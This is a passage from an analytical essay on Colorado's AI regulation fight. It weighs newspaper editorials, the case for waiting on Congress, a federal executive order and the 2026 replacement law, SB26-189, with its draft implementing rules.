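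Only one of the five editorials, The Gazette's *A flawed AI bill Polis might have to sign* (May 2026), named a company that was leaving. The company was Palantir, a data analytics firm that had announced in February that it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The Gazette's board wrote that the pending law was "reportedly" at least one factor. This is more specific than the earlier warnings of an exodus, but it doesn't show how much the law influenced the decision.

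### Waiting for Congress

The board's best argument was that a single national law would spare companies a patchwork of state rules. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) lends this some support. It notes that California adopted detailed rules on automated decision-making in 2025, so a vendor selling the same hiring software in California and Colorado would have had two sets of requirements to follow. But the Gazette's December editorial counted only four states with their own AI laws, which is a small patchwork, and Arnold & Porter also found several states, including Utah, scaling back or blocking AI legislation.

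Colorado Pols, a blog that said it had no strong position on the Colorado bills, had already answered the argument in August. It accepted that there was a case for federal regulation, but said the political climate in Washington was so hostile that asking for it was "tantamount to arguing for no regulation at all." It offered no further evidence for this political judgment.

Events mostly supported it. Caldara, who liked the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, blamed Republicans for stripping it from Trump's tax and spending bill in the summer of 2025. Congress could not agree even on a moratorium, which is much simpler than a national AI law because members have to agree only that states should stop making rules. In June 2026, eight months after the Gazette's board recommended waiting, Shannon was still calling on Congress to do the work of "drafting a national AI framework."

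"No regulation at all" was still too strong, because the Aurora applicant would have kept her rights under older discrimination law, though not the notice that might have led her to use them. A discrimination claim usually comes after the harm, whereas Langehennig, in *Colorado is pumping the brakes on first-of-its-kind AI regulation*, described the 2024 act as an attempt to govern high-risk systems "before they could cause real-world harm."

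The Gazette's board might have accepted that outcome. Its August editorial called algorithmic discrimination "a debatable concern," its December one asked Congress for "a light touch," and in May 2026 the board suggested that no one seemed sure what such discrimination was, or "whether it exists." The 2024 act did define it, but it is fair to ask whether it is common enough to need a new law. People who doubt that it is have little reason not to wait for Congress, while those who think faulty software is already turning people down for jobs and apartments will worry about the people it rejects in the meantime. The disagreement over Congress therefore depends largely on the size of the problem, but the editorials offer no evidence on that and do not examine any hiring, lending or housing system.

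### The executive order and the replacement law

The board also overstated what Trump's order did. It wrote that the order was "blocking states from mandating their own regulations," but according to the board's own summary, the order told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws, told the Commerce Department to list the objectionable ones, and threatened to withhold broadband and other grants. These measures put pressure on Colorado but did not cancel its law. The board partly conceded this when it worried that Colorado might not comply.

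A federal lawsuit followed this pressure, but the resulting stay of enforcement was not a ruling that the act was unconstitutional. According to Arnold & Porter, the case paused because a working group had proposed a bill likely to supersede the act. That bill became the basis for SB26-189, the 2026 replacement. The previous fall, Polis had convened a group of technology companies and consumer advocates to look for a compromise, and the Gazette's board had written then that it was "not hopeful" about the effort.

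In May 2026 the board called the replacement "a marked improvement" on the 2024 act, but still likely to do more harm than good. It still preferred a national law, but conceded that Polis might have to sign the replacement because otherwise "the far worse 2024 measure" would take effect.

The board also predicted "a torrent of litigation" from consumers who disliked a decision. The replacement law creates no new right to sue, so disliking a decision would not be grounds for a lawsuit. More people might bring claims under existing discrimination law once they learn from the law's notices that software helped reject them. The law's supporters would see those claims as a sign that the notices were working.

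The Colorado attorney general's office issued interim draft rules for the new law on October 6, 2026, without waiting for Congress, and kept the starting date of January 1, 2027. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies must follow them. He also complained that parts of the draft differed needlessly from comparable federal and state frameworks, a more practical version of the Gazette's objection to a patchwork. The office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations."
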